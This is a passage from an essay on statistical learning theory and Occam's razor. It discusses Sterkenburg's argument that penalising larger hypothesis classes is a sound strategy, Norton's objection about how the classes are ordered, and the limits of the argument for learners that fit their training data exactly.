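Sterkenburg (2026), in a second paper titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a middle position. Trading fit for simplicity is a strategy, and a strategy can be clever even if the world is complicated. Suppose that a learner has 100 nested classes, with capacities from 1 to 100, and 20,000 examples. If it treats the largest class as a single class, the bound on its error, beyond that of the best function available, is about 0.072, up to a constant factor. If it penalises the larger classes instead, the bound depends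 on where the best function lies:

- 0.021 if it is in the smallest class
- 0.040 if it is in the 25th
- 0.073 if it is only in the largest

The learner gains a lot if its ordering of the classes is lucky and loses almost nothing otherwise. It can also detect a bad ordering. When it selects a function from a small class, the training error reliably estimates the true error, so a bad ordering shows up as a high training error. Selecting from one of the largest classes is also a sign of a bad ordering. If the learner sees either sign, it can start again with different classes.

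This is a good but limited answer to Norton, and it applies to classes ordered by K. A learner that penalises steepness, and accepts some training error in return, has a sound policy even if it doesn't know that the true function is smooth. But the argument works equally well for any other ordering with the same capacities. A learner could defend measuring steepness with the rigged distance that makes fit B slightly smoother than fit A in the same way. Sterkenburg accepts this, since the theory doesn't determine which ordering to choose. Norton is right that the learner still needs an ordering that suits the problem if it is to expect low error, rather than just an accurate warning of high error.

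The defence also depends on accepting some training error. Sterkenburg leaves exact fits to later work, and in a paper with Herrmann and Romeijn concludes that the classical argument does not carry over to them. A learner that fits every label has zero training error whether the true function is fit A or fit B, so its training error cannot reveal that its preference for smooth functions is wrong. It needs evidence from outside the training set that the preference is right.
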